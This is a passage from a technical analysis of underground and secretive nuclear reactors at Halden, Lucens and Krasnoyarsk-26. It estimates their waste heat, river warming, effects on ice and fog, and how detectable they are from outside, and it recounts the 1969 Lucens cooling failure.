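At low flow the rise would be 0.39 °C. The full design power of 25 megawatts would warm the river by only 0.27 °C at average flow and 0.54 °C at low flow. When the mill was taking the steam, at most the subcooler's 5 megawatts would have reached the river, warming it by about 0.05 °C at average flow.

A good thermometer can measure a difference of a few tenths of a degree, but the mill would have made the result hard to interpret. The mill used about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018, an average of 137 megawatts, and nearly all of this ended up as heat. If a fifth of that heat had reached the Tista, it would have exceeded the reactor's entire output. Someone comparing the river's temperature above and below the site would have measured mostly the mill's heat. The temperature difference would have been much larger close to the reactor's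 outfall, but only while the operators were sending heat to the river.

### What an outsider could have noticed

A steam pipe ran from the hillside to a mill that already used large amounts of steam. Anyone who traced the pipe back to the tunnel would have found a source of heat inside the rock, but from a distance the pipe would have been hard to tell from the mill's other pipework.

The heat still reached the outdoors after the mill had used it. If all 18 megawatts had gone into drying paper, they would have evaporated about 26 tonnes of water an hour, which would have left the mill as warm, moist air. An observer would have seen somewhat more vapour over the mill and none over the hill.

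The mill's fuel deliveries are a less obvious clue. A boiler with 90 percent efficiency would have burned between 5,500 and 8,000 tonnes of oil a year to make the same amount of steam, or roughly one tanker lorry for every day the reactor ran. An analyst who knew how much paper the mill made and how much fuel it bought might have noticed that it bought less fuel than expected. However, better heat recovery inside the mill could have explained a difference of that size, since pulping alone yielded several times as much heat as the reactor.

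The steam deliveries and the option of sending heat to the river are documented, while the river temperatures, vapour and fuel savings are calculated. Nobody at Halden had reason to disguise these effects. By 2007 about 100 organisations in 17 countries were supporting the research there, and an early hazard study, *Safeguard Evaluation of the Halden Boiling Water Reactor*, openly placed the reactor in a rock hillside in the town. Halden is therefore good evidence that an industrial customer can take most of the heat from a plant inside a hill, but it did not test whether such a customer could hide the plant from someone looking for it.

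### The site since the reactor closed

In 2018 IFE's board decided not to restart the reactor or apply for a new operating licence when the existing one ran out in 2020. On 28 March 2025 the Norwegian government approved the reactor's transfer to the state decommissioning agency, NND, as the regulator DSA had recommended. The transfer took effect on 1 April and included 125 employees, according to IFE's *Historic transfer of nuclear facility* (2025).

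NND's safety report, written before the transfer, describes a reactor that still contained fuel and a control room staffed around the clock. The reactor needed very little cooling by then, because its decay heat had probably fallen to a few kilowatts in the several years since shutdown.

Pulpapernews' *Norske Skog divests Saugbrugs properties for NOK 720 million* reports that NND agreed to buy several properties on the mill's land to use while it dismantles the reactor.

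In February 2026 Norske Skog (2026) announced a letter of intent with the company Green Mountain to study building a data center at the mill's Saugbrugs site. The site's grid connection can carry about 250 megawatts, and Bernhard expects the mill to need an average of 103 after a planned expansion. A data center using the remaining capacity would release about eight times as much heat as the reactor did in 2007. The mill could not use that heat to make steam for drying paper, because cooling water usually leaves a data center at only a few tens of degrees.

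## Plant records from Lucens: a small power station in caverns and the failure of its cooling

The Lucens station had a turbine, as ADE-2 did, but apparently no customer for its waste heat. Its reactor produced about 28 to 30 MWt at full power, and its generator could supply 6 to 8 MWe. That left about 22 megawatts of heat to remove, slightly more than the Halden reactor produced in normal operation.

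Sources differ on the plant's power and on the date of its first chain reaction. Apel (1977), in *Weltweite Erfassung besonderer Vorkommnisse in Kernkraftwerken, Versuchs- und Forschungsreaktoren 1969*, a German survey of reactor incidents, gives 25 MWt and 8.5 MWe. The implied efficiency of 34 percent is too high for a small experimental plant whose magnesium fuel casings limited its temperature. The survey also dates the first chain reaction to December 1967. Wildi (2003), in *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*, a history of the Swiss reactor programme drawn largely from company and government archives, gives 29 December 1966. Wildi's date is better supported because he also describes the tests and repairs that filled the following year.

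### Three caverns at the end of a tunnel

The site lies two kilometres south-west of Lucens, on the left bank of the river Broye. A horizontal tunnel led 100 metres into the hill to three connected caverns. The reactor stood in the middle one, which was 17 metres across and 30 metres high. A machine cavern of 50 by 10 metres lay on one side and a store for fuel rods on the other. The reactor cavern was under about 40 metres of rock and had a lining of concrete and steel almost 3 metres thick. In the plans, the control room, offices, workshops and a building for radioactive waste stood outside.

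The designers chose heavy water over graphite partly because the reactor would be in a cavern. Heavy water slows neutrons in a smaller space, so the reactor needed less excavation. The designers put the fuel in many narrow pressure tubes because no Swiss company could make a single pressure vessel large enough for a reactor.

### From the fuel to the condenser

The 73 pressure tubes stood in a tank of heavy water. Blowers drove carbon dioxide gas through the tubes, where it took up heat from the uranium fuel. The hot gas then boiled ordinary water in a heat exchanger in the same cavern. The steam flowed to the machine cavern, drove the turbine and condensed. Only the condenser's cooling water had to flow between the caverns and the outdoors.

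Unlike at Halden, the heavy water at Lucens did not cool the fuel, but it still became warm. In reactors of this kind, roughly 5 percent of the heat appears in the heavy water instead of the fuel. At Lucens that would have been about 1.5 megawatts, which a separate cooler must have removed.

At full power, the station needed about half a cubic metre of cooling water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C in the condenser. One pipe about 60 centimetres wide could have brought the water in, and another could have taken it out.

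### River or cooling tower?

According to a project description from February 1962, cited by Wildi, the plant was to pump cooling water from the Broye into the mountain. The description lists no cooling tower among the surface buildings. The river was probably the final heat sink, but this is unconfirmed because neither Wildi nor Apel describes the cooling system as built.

The builders would have had a good reason to add a cooling tower, because the Broye is small. Near Lucens it probably carries about 5 cubic metres per second on average and perhaps 1 in a dry spell. These are rough estimates, not gauge readings, so the table below covers a wider range of flows. It shows how much the river would warm once the heat had mixed through all its water. The first case is full power. The second is 21 MWt, the highest power Wildi mentions for the tests, less a quarter for electricity.

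| River flow (m³/s) | Warming from 22 MW | Warming from 16 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 °C | 3.8 °C |
| 5 | 1.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 10 | 0.5 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 50 | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |

The reactor's warming of the river would have been measurable at any likely flow, and would have become hard to detect only at about ten times the estimated average flow. Sunshine or a tributary can also change a river's temperature by a few tenths of a degree between two points, but that difference would not have disappeared whenever the reactor stopped.

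A large nuclear station on a large river can have about the same effect. Swissinfo's *Swiss nuclear power plant reduces output to protect fish during heatwave* reports that Beznau, which takes its cooling water from the Aare, typically warms the river by 0.7 to 1 °C while producing some 6,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of almost 700 MWe, roughly a hundred times what Lucens could supply. A modest source of heat is therefore much easier to find on a small river.

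At full power in a dry spell, the station would have drawn about half the Broye's flow. The operators could have reduced power, let the cooling water warm by more than 10 °C, or used a cooling tower if they had one. A tower would have evaporated only about 9 litres of water per second, but that is some 32 tonnes of vapour an hour, which would have been easy to see on a cold day.

### A few months of operation

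No measurements support these calculations, and the station ran too briefly to provide a good record. It first produced electricity on 29 January 1968. A ten-day continuous test followed in April and May, and on 10 May the builders handed the station to a regional utility, Energie de l'Ouest Suisse. A staff of 80 ran the reactor almost without a break for three months, but had to shut it down in October to repair the blowers. They next started it on 21 January 1969, for the last time.

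The Swiss Federal Council (1991) later described the whole period as a first series of trials. The reactor never ran through a full winter, and there is no sign that it ever ran for long at full power. Even complete river temperature records from those months could not have shown how the station affected the Broye from season to season, or whether an outsider would have noticed it in an ordinary year. The absence of reports of warm water or vapour is therefore weak evidence of how easily a similar plant could be hidden.

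### How the cooling failed

The accident began with the blowers. Their shafts had water seals to stop radioactive gas from escaping, and water from these seals leaked into the gas circuit during a test in May 1967 and again in 1968. The manufacturer, Escher Wyss, modified the blowers more than once but never sealed them satisfactorily.

Several litres of water collected in the fuel elements, the lowest point of the circuit, and stayed there while the reactor stood idle over the winter. The water corroded the elements, and the corrosion products narrowed the gas passages. Staff noticed unusually moist gas in the days before the restart. A dryer brought the moisture back to normal but did not clear the passages.

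An official commission took ten years to investigate the accident and published its report in June 1979. Wildi and Weibel draw on that report, and the times below come from their accounts.

| Time on 21 January 1969 | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | Operators begin the start-up |
| 04:23 | The chain reaction becomes self-sustaining |
| During the day | Power rises to 9 MWt |
| 17:14 | Power reaches 12 MWt |
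| 17:20 | The reactor shuts down automatically, and many alarms sound almost at once |
| About 18:00 | Staff detect rising radioactivity in the other caverns |
| 18:15 | Staff in the control room receive orders to wear masks |

At low power, the narrowed passages still let through enough gas. As the power rose after 17:00, several fuel elements began to overheat. The magnesium casing of element 59, the most corroded, melted at about 600 °C and blocked the remaining passage. The uranium then melted too, and the element began to burn. The pressure tube around it burst, as did all five membranes that protected the heavy-water tank from excess pressure. The explosion threw heavy water and molten radioactive material into the cavern. Apel reports that a room below the reactor caught all of the 20,000 litres of heavy water that ran out.

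The reactor as a whole was far from its limit. At 12 MWt, each of the 73 tubes had to remove about 165 kilowatts on average, compared with 410 at the full power of 30 MWt. The blowers could easily supply enough gas for that, but the gas could not reach the fuel in element 59. Blocking one tube completely would have reduced the total flow by little more than 1 percent, so measuring the total flow could hardly have revealed the problem. A thermometer in each element might have revealed it, but the builders had left some out to save money.

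The builders received one warning about the fuel in November 1966, when a Lucens element overheated and melted during a test in Diorit, a research reactor at Würenlingen. The safety authorities let them use the same design but restricted their reactor's power. Rudolf Meier, who then worked at Würenlingen, later said that the accident was only a matter of time. The commission concluded that the fault in the Diorit test had played no part at Lucens.

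Many members of the commission also belonged to the bodies that had approved the reactor, so they were poorly placed to judge whether it should have had a licence. Their explanation of the physical cause is more convincing, because specialists found corrosion in the dismantled fuel elements and experiments confirmed that water had collected in them.

### What the rock held back

In early summer 1965 the builders raised the pressure in the reactor cavern to see whether gas would leave through a drainage system designed to receive it. The cavern leaked in several places, and some of the gas passed through the rock into the drains of the neighbouring caverns. From there, radioactive material could have escaped outdoors. The builders then redesigned the drainage so that water from all three caverns would go to tanks for checking and cleaning.

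The redesign did not make the reactor cavern airtight. Swissinfo (2019) reports that radiation behind the cavern's door was too strong for the instruments to measure. Radioactivity also reached the control room, 100 metres away, and a team working on the turbine in the machine cavern received some radiation.

Wildi and Weibel describe the control room as next to the reactor cavern. However, the 1962 plan put it outside, and 100 metres is also the length of the access tunnel, so the room was probably near the tunnel mouth. If so, the gas probably travelled most of the way through tunnels, ventilation ducts or drains rather than through the porous rock. It might have leaked through a few metres of concrete and sandstone into the next cavern, but it is unlikely to have crossed 100 metres of rock in less than an hour.

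Very little radioactivity escaped outdoors. Two specialists drove through the surrounding villages all night taking measurements and found only a slight increase, far below the legal limits. Apel says the containment confined the contamination to the plant, which is nearly right. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s first nuclear plant decommissioned*, the inquiry found that neither the staff nor the environment had received dangerous doses.

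It is harder to say how much of this protection came from the mountain. Wildi argues that the cavern was unnecessary, because its concrete lining would have met the safety rules for a reactor building even without rock around it. The rock also let in about 5 cubic metres of groundwater a day, a problem a surface building would not have had. But the lining leaked, and the rock and closed tunnels beyond it probably held back some of the gas. Even a short delay would have helped, since Weibel gives the half-lives of the radioactive substances as minutes to a few hours.

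Swiss power companies had turned against caverns well before the accident. The first studies for Beznau, in 1963, still placed the reactor underground. After seeing the difficulties at Lucens, Beznau's planners chose a surface building with two containment shells, which promised better protection at a lower cost.

### Heat after the shutdown

A standard approximation gives the decay heat that remained after the automatic shutdown:

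decay heat / earlier power = 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The table applies the formula to 21 January, assuming 13 hours at 12 MWt and an earlier run of three months at 20 MWt that ended in October. The last column shows what the decay heat would have been if the reactor had just run for three months at its full 30 MWt.

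| Time since shutdown | 21 January 1969 | After three months at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 250 kW | 740 kW |
| 1 hour | 65 kW | 280 kW |
| 1 day | 13 kW | 110 kW |
| 1 week | 7 kW | 50 kW |

Fortunately, the reactor had been running for only half a day, at well under half its full power, so a day after the accident the wreck was producing about an eighth as much heat as it would have after a long run at full power.

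This mattered because the operators had to choose between keeping air moving and keeping radioactive gas inside. They switched off the ventilation for all the caverns, which also stopped it removing heat. The reactor cavern's walls, floor and ceiling covered about 2,000 square metres. Concrete kept 20 °C warmer than before would still absorb around 70 watts per square metre after a day, or 140 kilowatts over the whole surface. The lining could therefore have absorbed all the decay heat while warming by only a few degrees, although the damaged fuel would have stayed much hotter.

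A day after shutting down from 2,000 MWt, one of the large Soviet reactors, by contrast, would still have produced about 10 megawatts of heat, far too much for the walls of any ordinary reactor hall to absorb.

### Few ways in and out

Everything at Lucens had to pass through a few tunnels and shafts, whereas engineers can often add another pipe, duct or door to a building on the surface. Radioactive gas could also escape through each of these openings. The larger tunnel used to bring in the reactor's components ended at an armoured door, which the designers intended to keep bolted except during major work. Because ventilation was limited during construction, the concrete took several months to dry enough for painting.

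After the accident, the shortage of routes made it hard to find out what had happened. The instrument readings were so strange that the operators could not be sure the control rods had gone in, and nobody could go and look. Several days passed before groups of two to four people could enter the reactor cavern, for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. To see the underside of the reactor, workers pushed a remote-controlled television camera in from a neighbouring cavern.

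The first long visits took place on 3 March, six weeks after the accident, once workers had built airlocks, showers and a supply of breathing air. A witness cited by Swissinfo said that the original decontamination showers had been out of order on the day of the accident, so contaminated staff had to wash in a temporary facility without hot water. Workers finished dismantling the reactor and cleaning the caverns at the end of 1971.

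Engineers can reduce this problem by giving an underground plant separate tunnels for cooling water, air and people, with a spare for each. Each additional tunnel costs money, needs its own seal and gives an outside observer another entrance or vent to find.

Water remained a problem after the reactor was gone. Damp ruled out a plan to store radioactive waste in the caverns, and when the canton of Vaud turned the machine cavern into a store for museum collections, it had to build a watertight metal structure inside. Weibel reports that the Federal Office of Public Health still finds traces of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in water seeping out of the hill. He attributes it to the reactor's cooling water, but the reactor was cooled by gas, so the tritium more likely came from the heavy water.

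## What happened to the Yenisei's temperature and ice

Since 1967, the Krasnoyarsk hydroelectric dam has kept the Yenisei free of ice in winter near Krasnoyarsk-26, about 85 kilometres downstream. The open water is commonly attributed to the plant's reactors, but the dam is a much larger source of heat. It is a confounder, because it produces the same signature as the reactors would. In their first years, the reactors may well have opened 10 or 20 kilometres of river below the plant.

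### What the dam did to the river

Waters and colleagues give the river's average flow at Bazaicha, 7 kilometres above the city of Krasnoyarsk, for the 65 years before the dam began operating and the 20 years after. The last two columns of the table are estimates of how much AD and ADE-1, at their combined full power of 4,000 MWt, would have warmed the river once their heat had mixed through all of it.

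| Month | Flow before the dam (m³/s) | Flow after (m³/s) | Warming before | Warming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 597 | 2,356 | 1.6 °C | 0.4 °C |
| February | 523 | 2,557 | 1.8 °C | 0.4 °C |
| March | 491 | 2,486 | 1.9 °C | 0.4 °C |
| June | 8,930 | 3,239 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| September | 3,460 | 3,004 | 0.3 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Whole year | 2,920 | 2,754 | 0.3 °C | 0.3 °C |

The reservoir holds back the spring flood, and the power station releases it over the rest of the year. With the dam, the February flow rose almost fivefold, although the yearly average hardly changed. In the driest February before the dam, at the average flow of 355 cubic metres per second, the same reactors would have warmed the river by 2.7 °C.

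The dam also made the winter water warmer. Water in a reservoir settles into layers of different temperature, and dams that release the bottom layer cool the river below them in summer and warm it in winter (Fukś, 2024, *Assessment of the impact of dam reservoirs on river ice cover*). Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C, so the deepest water can stay a few degrees above freezing while ice covers the surface. Water leaves the Krasnoyarsk dam at between 2 and 12 °C over the year (Shaparev, Tokarev and Yakubailik, 2022, *Fogs on the Yenisei River, Krasnoyarsk, Russia*). Before the dam, the river froze over in winter, so the water under the ice must have been very close to 0 °C.

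The best evidence that the dam is responsible for the open water comes from the city of Krasnoyarsk, which lies upstream of the reactors. Waters and colleagues report that the river there now stays open all year. They give the city's distance from the plant as 38 kilometres in one place and 60 in another, but at either distance the reactors could not have warmed the water upstream. Matuzko, in *Assessment of thermal Conditions in Krasnoyarsk Urban Area*, also attributes the open water in the city to the hydroelectric station. Shiklomanov, Lammers and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in river temperature, discharge and heat flux*, modelled the whole Yenisei basin and also found unfrozen water in winter below its large dams.

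The open water also reaches well past the plant. Shaparev and colleagues report that it extends up to about 300 kilometres below the dam. On 11 January 2020, almost ten years after the last reactor closed, a European Sentinel-2 satellite photographed steam fog, which forms over open water in severe cold. The fog covered almost all of the first 200 kilometres below the dam and continued in separate patches to about 300 kilometres. The plant's main outfall is 85 kilometres below the dam, so the river was open for at least another 115 kilometres downstream of it.

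### How much ice the reactors could have melted

Before 1967 the river arrived at the plant frozen and almost exactly at 0 °C. Any heat the reactors added could keep water open until it had all escaped through the surface:

open area = heat entering the river / heat lost per square metre of open water

In a Siberian winter, open water might lose 400 watts per square metre. At that rate, 4,000 megawatts of heat would keep 10 square kilometres free of ice. Waters and colleagues give the river at Krasnoyarsk an average width of one kilometre, which would make the ice-free stretch 10 kilometres long. The river is narrower near the plant. *Modelling Summer Water Temperature on the Yenisei River* (Shaparev, 2019) gives widths of 580 metres at 77 kilometres below the dam and 450 metres at 124 kilometres. At a width of 500 metres, the ice-free stretch would be 20 kilometres long.

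The formula does not include the river's flow because a larger flow warms less but has more water to cool, and these two effects cancel. The dam therefore reduced the temperature rise from the reactors, but not the area of water their heat could keep from freezing.

The air temperature matters much more. The average January temperature at Krasnoyarsk is about −18 °C, and the record low is −55 °C. The table uses an assumed heat loss from open water of 20 watts per square metre for each degree the water is warmer than the air, so water at 0 °C loses 400 watts per square metre when the air is at −20 °C. Wind, cloud and humidity would change these estimates.

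| Heat entering the river | −10 °C | −20 °C | −30 °C | −40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,450 MW: AD alone at its design power | 7 km² | 4 km² | 2 km² | 2 km² |
| 3,200 MW: AD and ADE-1 at their yearly average | 16 km² | 8 km² | 5 km² | 4 km² |
| 4,000 MW: AD and ADE-1 at full power | 20 km² | 10 km² | 7 km² | 5 km² |
| 5,500 MW: all three at full power, less ADE-2's electricity and town heating | 28 km² | 14 km² | 9 km² | 7 km² |
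| 510 MW: ADE-2 alone in January, in its last years | 3 km² | 1 km² | 1 km² | 1 km² |

Three reactors at full power could have kept only about 55 kilometres of a 500-metre-wide river free of ice in mild winter weather, and a quarter of that in a severe frost. They could not have kept the Yenisei open for hundreds of kilometres.

The size of the gap would also have varied with the reactors' operation. If both older reactors had shut down when the air was at −20 °C, the open water would have frozen within hours of cooling to 0 °C, and the new ice could have been several centimetres thick a day later. If the reactors had stayed off long enough for thick ice to form, clearing it again would have been slower. Four thousand megawatts of heat can melt only about 1.1 square kilometres of metre-thick ice a day, even if none escapes to the air.

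### Checking the heat loss

The figure of 400 watts per square metre needs checking because the answer depends directly on it. The best measurements come from just below the dam, where the water cooled by about 2 °C as it flowed through the first 40 kilometres in the winters between 2021 and 2025 (Zavoruev, Dergunov and colleagues, 2025, *A Measurement Complex for Studying the Thermophysical Characteristics of the Yenisei River*).

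A flow of 2,500 cubic metres per second that cools by 2 °C loses about 21,000 megawatts of heat. Shaparev gives the river's width as 520 metres at the dam and 830 metres 40 kilometres downstream. With an average width of 700 metres over that stretch, the surface would lose about 750 watts per square metre. With a flow of 2,000 cubic metres per second and a width of one kilometre, it would lose about 420. The measured cooling therefore suggests that 400 watts is on the low side. At 750 watts, AD and ADE-1 would have kept only about 5 square kilometres free of ice.

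Shaparev's heat-exchange equations suggest the opposite. He wrote them for a summer day, but they also work for winter conditions. On 11 January 2020 the air was calm, at about −18 °C and 80 percent relative humidity, and the water at Krasnoyarsk was at 3 °C. The equations then give a heat loss of about 280 watts per square metre. The water radiates more than half of this heat, and most of the rest warms the air above it. Any wind would increase the loss, so 280 watts per square metre is close to the minimum at that temperature.

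The length of open water on the same day provides another check. At January's average flow, water at 3 °C carries about 30,000 megawatts more heat than water at 0 °C. If it lost 400 watts per square metre, it would reach 0 °C after about 75 square kilometres, or 150 kilometres of a river 500 metres wide. That point is about 190 kilometres below the dam, close to where the continuous fog ended. At 750 watts per square metre, it would have reached 0 °C about 120 kilometres below the dam.

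A value of 400 watts is therefore reasonable for ordinary winter weather, and values from 750 down to 280 watts give an open area of 5 to 14 square kilometres. The calculation still leaves out the patches of open water beyond 200 kilometres. A fast river doesn't freeze over as soon as it cools to 0 °C, because the current carries loose ice downstream until it jams. Before the dam, the Yenisei had only a fifth of its present February flow and presumably ran more slowly, so ice could have closed the gap below the reactors sooner.

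### The dam's heat and the reactors' heat

The dam's winter releases carry far more heat than the reactors produced. At the average February flow, the water carries about 21,000 megawatts of heat if it leaves at 2 °C and about 32,000 if it leaves at 3 °C, measured relative to water at freezing point. These figures are five to eight times the heat from AD and ADE-1 at full power.

The reservoir absorbed most of this heat from the sun and air in summer, and its deep water held it until winter. The heat is not waste from the power station.

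Once the dam was running, it kept the water beside the plant open, so the reactors' heat no longer made a gap in the ice there but delayed freezing further downstream. If open water lost 400 watts per square metre, 4,000 megawatts would have moved the place where the river froze, more than 100 kilometres below the plant, about 20 kilometres further downstream. A change in the weather could move it much more. Water that travelled 150 kilometres before freezing at −20 °C might travel about 100 kilometres at −30 °C and 300 at −10 °C.

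Before 1967, the visible sign of the reactors was therefore a hole in the ice that began at the outfall. Once the dam was affecting the river, an observer would have had to look elsewhere, for a modest shift in an ice edge that also moved with the weather.

### Warm water along the right bank

Near the outfall, the heat had not yet mixed through the whole river. Researchers can use radioactive material in the water to measure how quickly the discharge spread.

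*Migration of radioactive contaminants discharged into the Yenisei river* (2002), a paper from the Russian research organisation Typhoon, reports that sodium-24, phosphorus-32 and chromium-51 travel dissolved in the water. Most of the other radioactive substances travel mainly on suspended particles, which can settle. Sodium-24 and phosphorus-32 are therefore better indicators of where warm water would go.

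Waters and colleagues list how much of each the plant released in 1994 and the concentrations in the river that year. Dividing each release by the river's average annual flow gives the concentration that complete mixing would have produced. Radioactivity in the table is in becquerels, or decays per second.

| Tracer | If fully mixed (Bq/L) | Measured 250 m below the outfall (Bq/L) | Measured about 10 km below (Bq/L) |
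|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-24 | 0.79 | 19 | 2.3 |
| Phosphorus-32 | 0.21 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| Cobalt-60 | 0.0009 | 0.011 | 0.0030 |

The concentrations were 9 to 24 times the fully mixed value 250 metres downstream, and still two to three times that value at about 10 kilometres. The sampling point there was just upstream of Bolshoi Balchug, a village on the right bank, the same side as the plant. Waters and colleagues give its distance below the outfall as 10 kilometres in one passage and 15 in another.

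If heat from AD and ADE-1 mixed in the same way after the dam was built, the water near the right bank would have been 3 to 9 °C warmer than the rest of the river at 250 metres and roughly 1 °C warmer at 10 kilometres. These figures are rough because the sodium and phosphorus ratios at 250 metres differ by more than a factor of two, although both substances dissolve and their ratios should agree. The 1994 releases also came mostly from ADE-2, which used a different outfall from the older reactors.

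In August and September 1990, while all three reactors were running, specialists from the Soviet hydrometeorological service and the Academy of Sciences surveyed the river from Krasnoyarsk to Igarka, in the far north. They found that the discharge mixed slowly over a much greater distance, with higher contamination along the right side of the river for 250 kilometres below the outfall. Some of this contamination had probably settled near the bank over the years, so the survey is weaker evidence for the path of the warm water than the dissolved tracers are.

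Slow mixing would have made the gap in the ice before 1967 longer and narrower. If the warm water had stayed within 200 metres of the right bank, 10 square kilometres of open water would have formed a strip 50 kilometres long, with ice still covering the rest of the river. The warm water would have spread out as it flowed, so the real shape was probably between such a strip and a short gap across the full width.

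After 1967, with the dam in place, the reactors' effect on the river's temperature was smaller but would have extended much further downstream. The open river lost heat at nearly the same rate with or without the reactors, so water that started 0.4 °C warmer would have lost only about a tenth of that difference over 100 kilometres in an average winter.

### Fog at Krasnoyarsk

Waters and colleagues report that Krasnoyarsk had 32 hours of fog in 1958, the year the AD reactor started, and 781 hours in 1970. The dam is a much more likely cause of the increase than the reactors.

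Fog from the reactors would usually have drifted away from Krasnoyarsk, because the city is upstream of the plant and the wind blows from the west or south-west 55 percent of the time. The kinds of fog in the city also changed in a way that is consistent with the dam being the cause. Before the dam, according to Shaparev and colleagues, the city's fogs formed as the land cooled at night or as moist air drifted in. The dam added two kinds that form over the river.

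Steam fog forms in autumn, winter and early spring, when vapour from the open water meets very cold air. In 2020 it appeared when the water was 8 to 25 °C warmer than the air, the relative humidity was above 75 percent and there was almost no wind. Hrebtov and Hanjalic, in *Numerical Study of Winter Diurnal Convection Over the City of Krasnoyarsk*, simulated air rising over an unfrozen river in winter. In the simulation, the river's heat and moisture produced rolling banks of fog and small whirling columns called steam devils.

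The other kind, cooling fog, forms in summer when moist air passes over colder water. In 2020 it appeared when the air was up to 6 °C warmer than the river. The reactors warmed the river in every season, so they could not have caused this kind of fog and would have made it slightly less likely. But the dam cools the river in summer, and Shaparev and colleagues estimate that the water travels 700 kilometres before returning to its natural summer temperature.

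The rise from 32 to 781 hours of fog a year still exaggerates the dam's effect, because these are the lowest and highest figures on record. The long-term average is 114 hours, so unusual weather must have contributed to the 1970 figure. Smoke from a growing industrial city may also have helped fog to form.

The reactors probably made their own fog near the plant. Water close to boiling steams heavily in cold air, and before 1967 the reactors discharged it into a river that was otherwise covered in ice. No fog observations from that stretch in those years appear to have been published.

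### What a thermal satellite could have seen

A satellite with a thermal infrared camera can measure the temperature of a river's surface. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, note that other researchers had already used the American satellite Landsat 5 to find warm reactor water in lakes and rivers. Zhang and von Hippel themselves studied the plumes of large cooling towers and the warm roofs of uranium enrichment plants.

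Some of the clearest examples of warm-water plumes come from lakes and ponds. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) describes Landsat 5 images of the lake that cooled the reactors at Mayak. In August 1987 the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In May 1993, after the last graphite reactor had closed, the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. Other reactors were still running, and the lake was probably colder in May. A plume's extra warmth is therefore a poor measure of reactor power unless the season and the water's natural temperature are also known.

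At Chernobyl, warm water from four reactors covered more than 10 square kilometres of a cooling pond. NASA's *Landsat 5 images of Chernobyl* shows the pond before and after the accident in April 1986. Zhang writes that the thermal images confirmed that all four reactors had shut down. A pond is easier to watch than a river because the warm water stays in one place.

The thermal camera on Landsat 5, launched in 1984, had pixels 120 metres across and could distinguish temperature differences of about 0.5 to 1 °C. Near the plant, the Yenisei is only four or five pixels wide. Going by the tracer measurements, the camera could probably have detected the plume from AD and ADE-1 for the first several kilometres along the right bank. Once the plume had fully mixed with the river, the warming of 0.4 °C would have been too small to detect.

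The two older reactors had stopped running before more sensitive instruments became available. When the ASTER camera was launched in December 1999, only ADE-2 was still running. ASTER could distinguish temperature differences of 0.2 °C, with pixels 90 metres wide. In January, at the power of its last years, ADE-2 would have warmed the river by only 0.05 °C once its discharge had mixed in. The rise 250 metres from the outfall would have been around 0.5 to 1.2 °C, but the plume there might have been narrower than one pixel.

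Newer thermal cameras can find smaller sources. *Use case*, from SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, describes the North Korean nuclear site at Yongbyon in late 2023. Images from 28 October showed little heat. By 23 November, warm water was flowing out near a pumping station, and on 6 December it was visible at two outlets. The site's older reactor has an electrical capacity of only 5 MWe, though a larger reactor was starting up beside it.

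Measuring a reactor's power from its plume is harder than finding the plume. According to *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, an analyst needs to know the volume and temperature of the discharge before it mixes with other water. The analyst must then add up the extra warmth over the whole surface layer and estimate the layer's depth, which depends on how strongly the wind stirs it.

In winter, a thermal camera could also have missed part of the plume in the Yenisei, because it detects only the surface. The method relies on warm water floating, but near 0 °C, slightly warmer water is denser. Once the plume had cooled to about 4 °C, it would have tended to sink, although the current would also have stirred the river.

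Cloud is a more ordinary problem. It covers Krasnoyarsk for at least half the year, according to Shaparev and colleagues, who found only a few scenes with visible fog in the 2020 archives of four satellite systems. Over about two years, an American research satellite took between 10 and 33 good clear images of each of five power plants.

Zhang also mentions hiding a warm discharge by releasing it through a long perforated pipe in deep water. In the Yenisei after 1967, such a pipe could have reduced the warming to 0.4 °C almost at once, too little for Landsat 5 to detect. It would not have worked in the winters before the dam, because even evenly mixed heat would have melted the ice or kept it from forming, and open water looks dark against snow in an ordinary photograph.

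### The start-ups and closures as experiments

The reactors started and stopped on known dates, and the dam began operating in between. Each of these events should have left a trace in the river. The expected effects below are estimates for an air temperature of −20 °C and a river 500 metres wide.

| Change | Heat added or removed | Expected effect in winter | Published observations |
|---|---|---|---|
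| Three reactors start, 1958–1964 | Up to 5,500 MW added | A new gap in the ice below the plant, up to 14 km² | None found |
| Dam begins operating, 1967 | 21,000–32,000 MW added | Open water from the dam to well past the plant | River open all year, including upstream of the plant |
| AD and ADE-1 close, 1992 | Up to 4,000 MW removed | Mixed river 0.4 °C cooler; ice edge up to 20 km nearer the plant | None found for temperature or ice |
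| ADE-2 closes, 2010 | About 510 MW removed | Mixed river 0.05 °C cooler; ice edge 2–3 km nearer the plant | None found |

The years from 1958 to 1967 are the best test of the claim about ice, because the reactors were running and the river upstream still froze. The test was strongest at the end of this period, when the reactors' power was highest. If each reactor took three to five years to reach its full raised power, as Diakov assumed, AD and ADE-1 ran together at 4,000 MWt for only one to three winters before the dam changed the flow.

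No ice record or winter photograph from below the outfall in those years seems to have been published, though such records may well exist. Waters and colleagues reproduce daily water levels for 1966 from Atamanovo, a village below the plant, so someone was reading a gauge there in the last full year before the dam. Observers at river gauges often note ice too. If their notes survive, the freezing dates at Atamanovo and Krasnoyarsk before and after August 1958 would probably show whether the reactors affected the ice. If the river began freezing later at Atamanovo but not at Krasnoyarsk, that would point to the reactors.

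American Corona satellites also photographed nuclear sites between 1960 and 1972. Zhang reproduces their pictures of reactors at Tomsk-7 and at Jiuquan in China, but none of Krasnoyarsk-26. The best Corona cameras could resolve details of about 1.8 metres, but even a much coarser picture could have shown a strip of open water hundreds of metres wide if the satellite passed over on a clear winter day.

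Of the four changes, only the dam has a well-documented effect. That effect makes later observations hard to use, because a traveller who saw open water beside the plant in the 1970s or 1980s could not have told from it whether the reactors were running.

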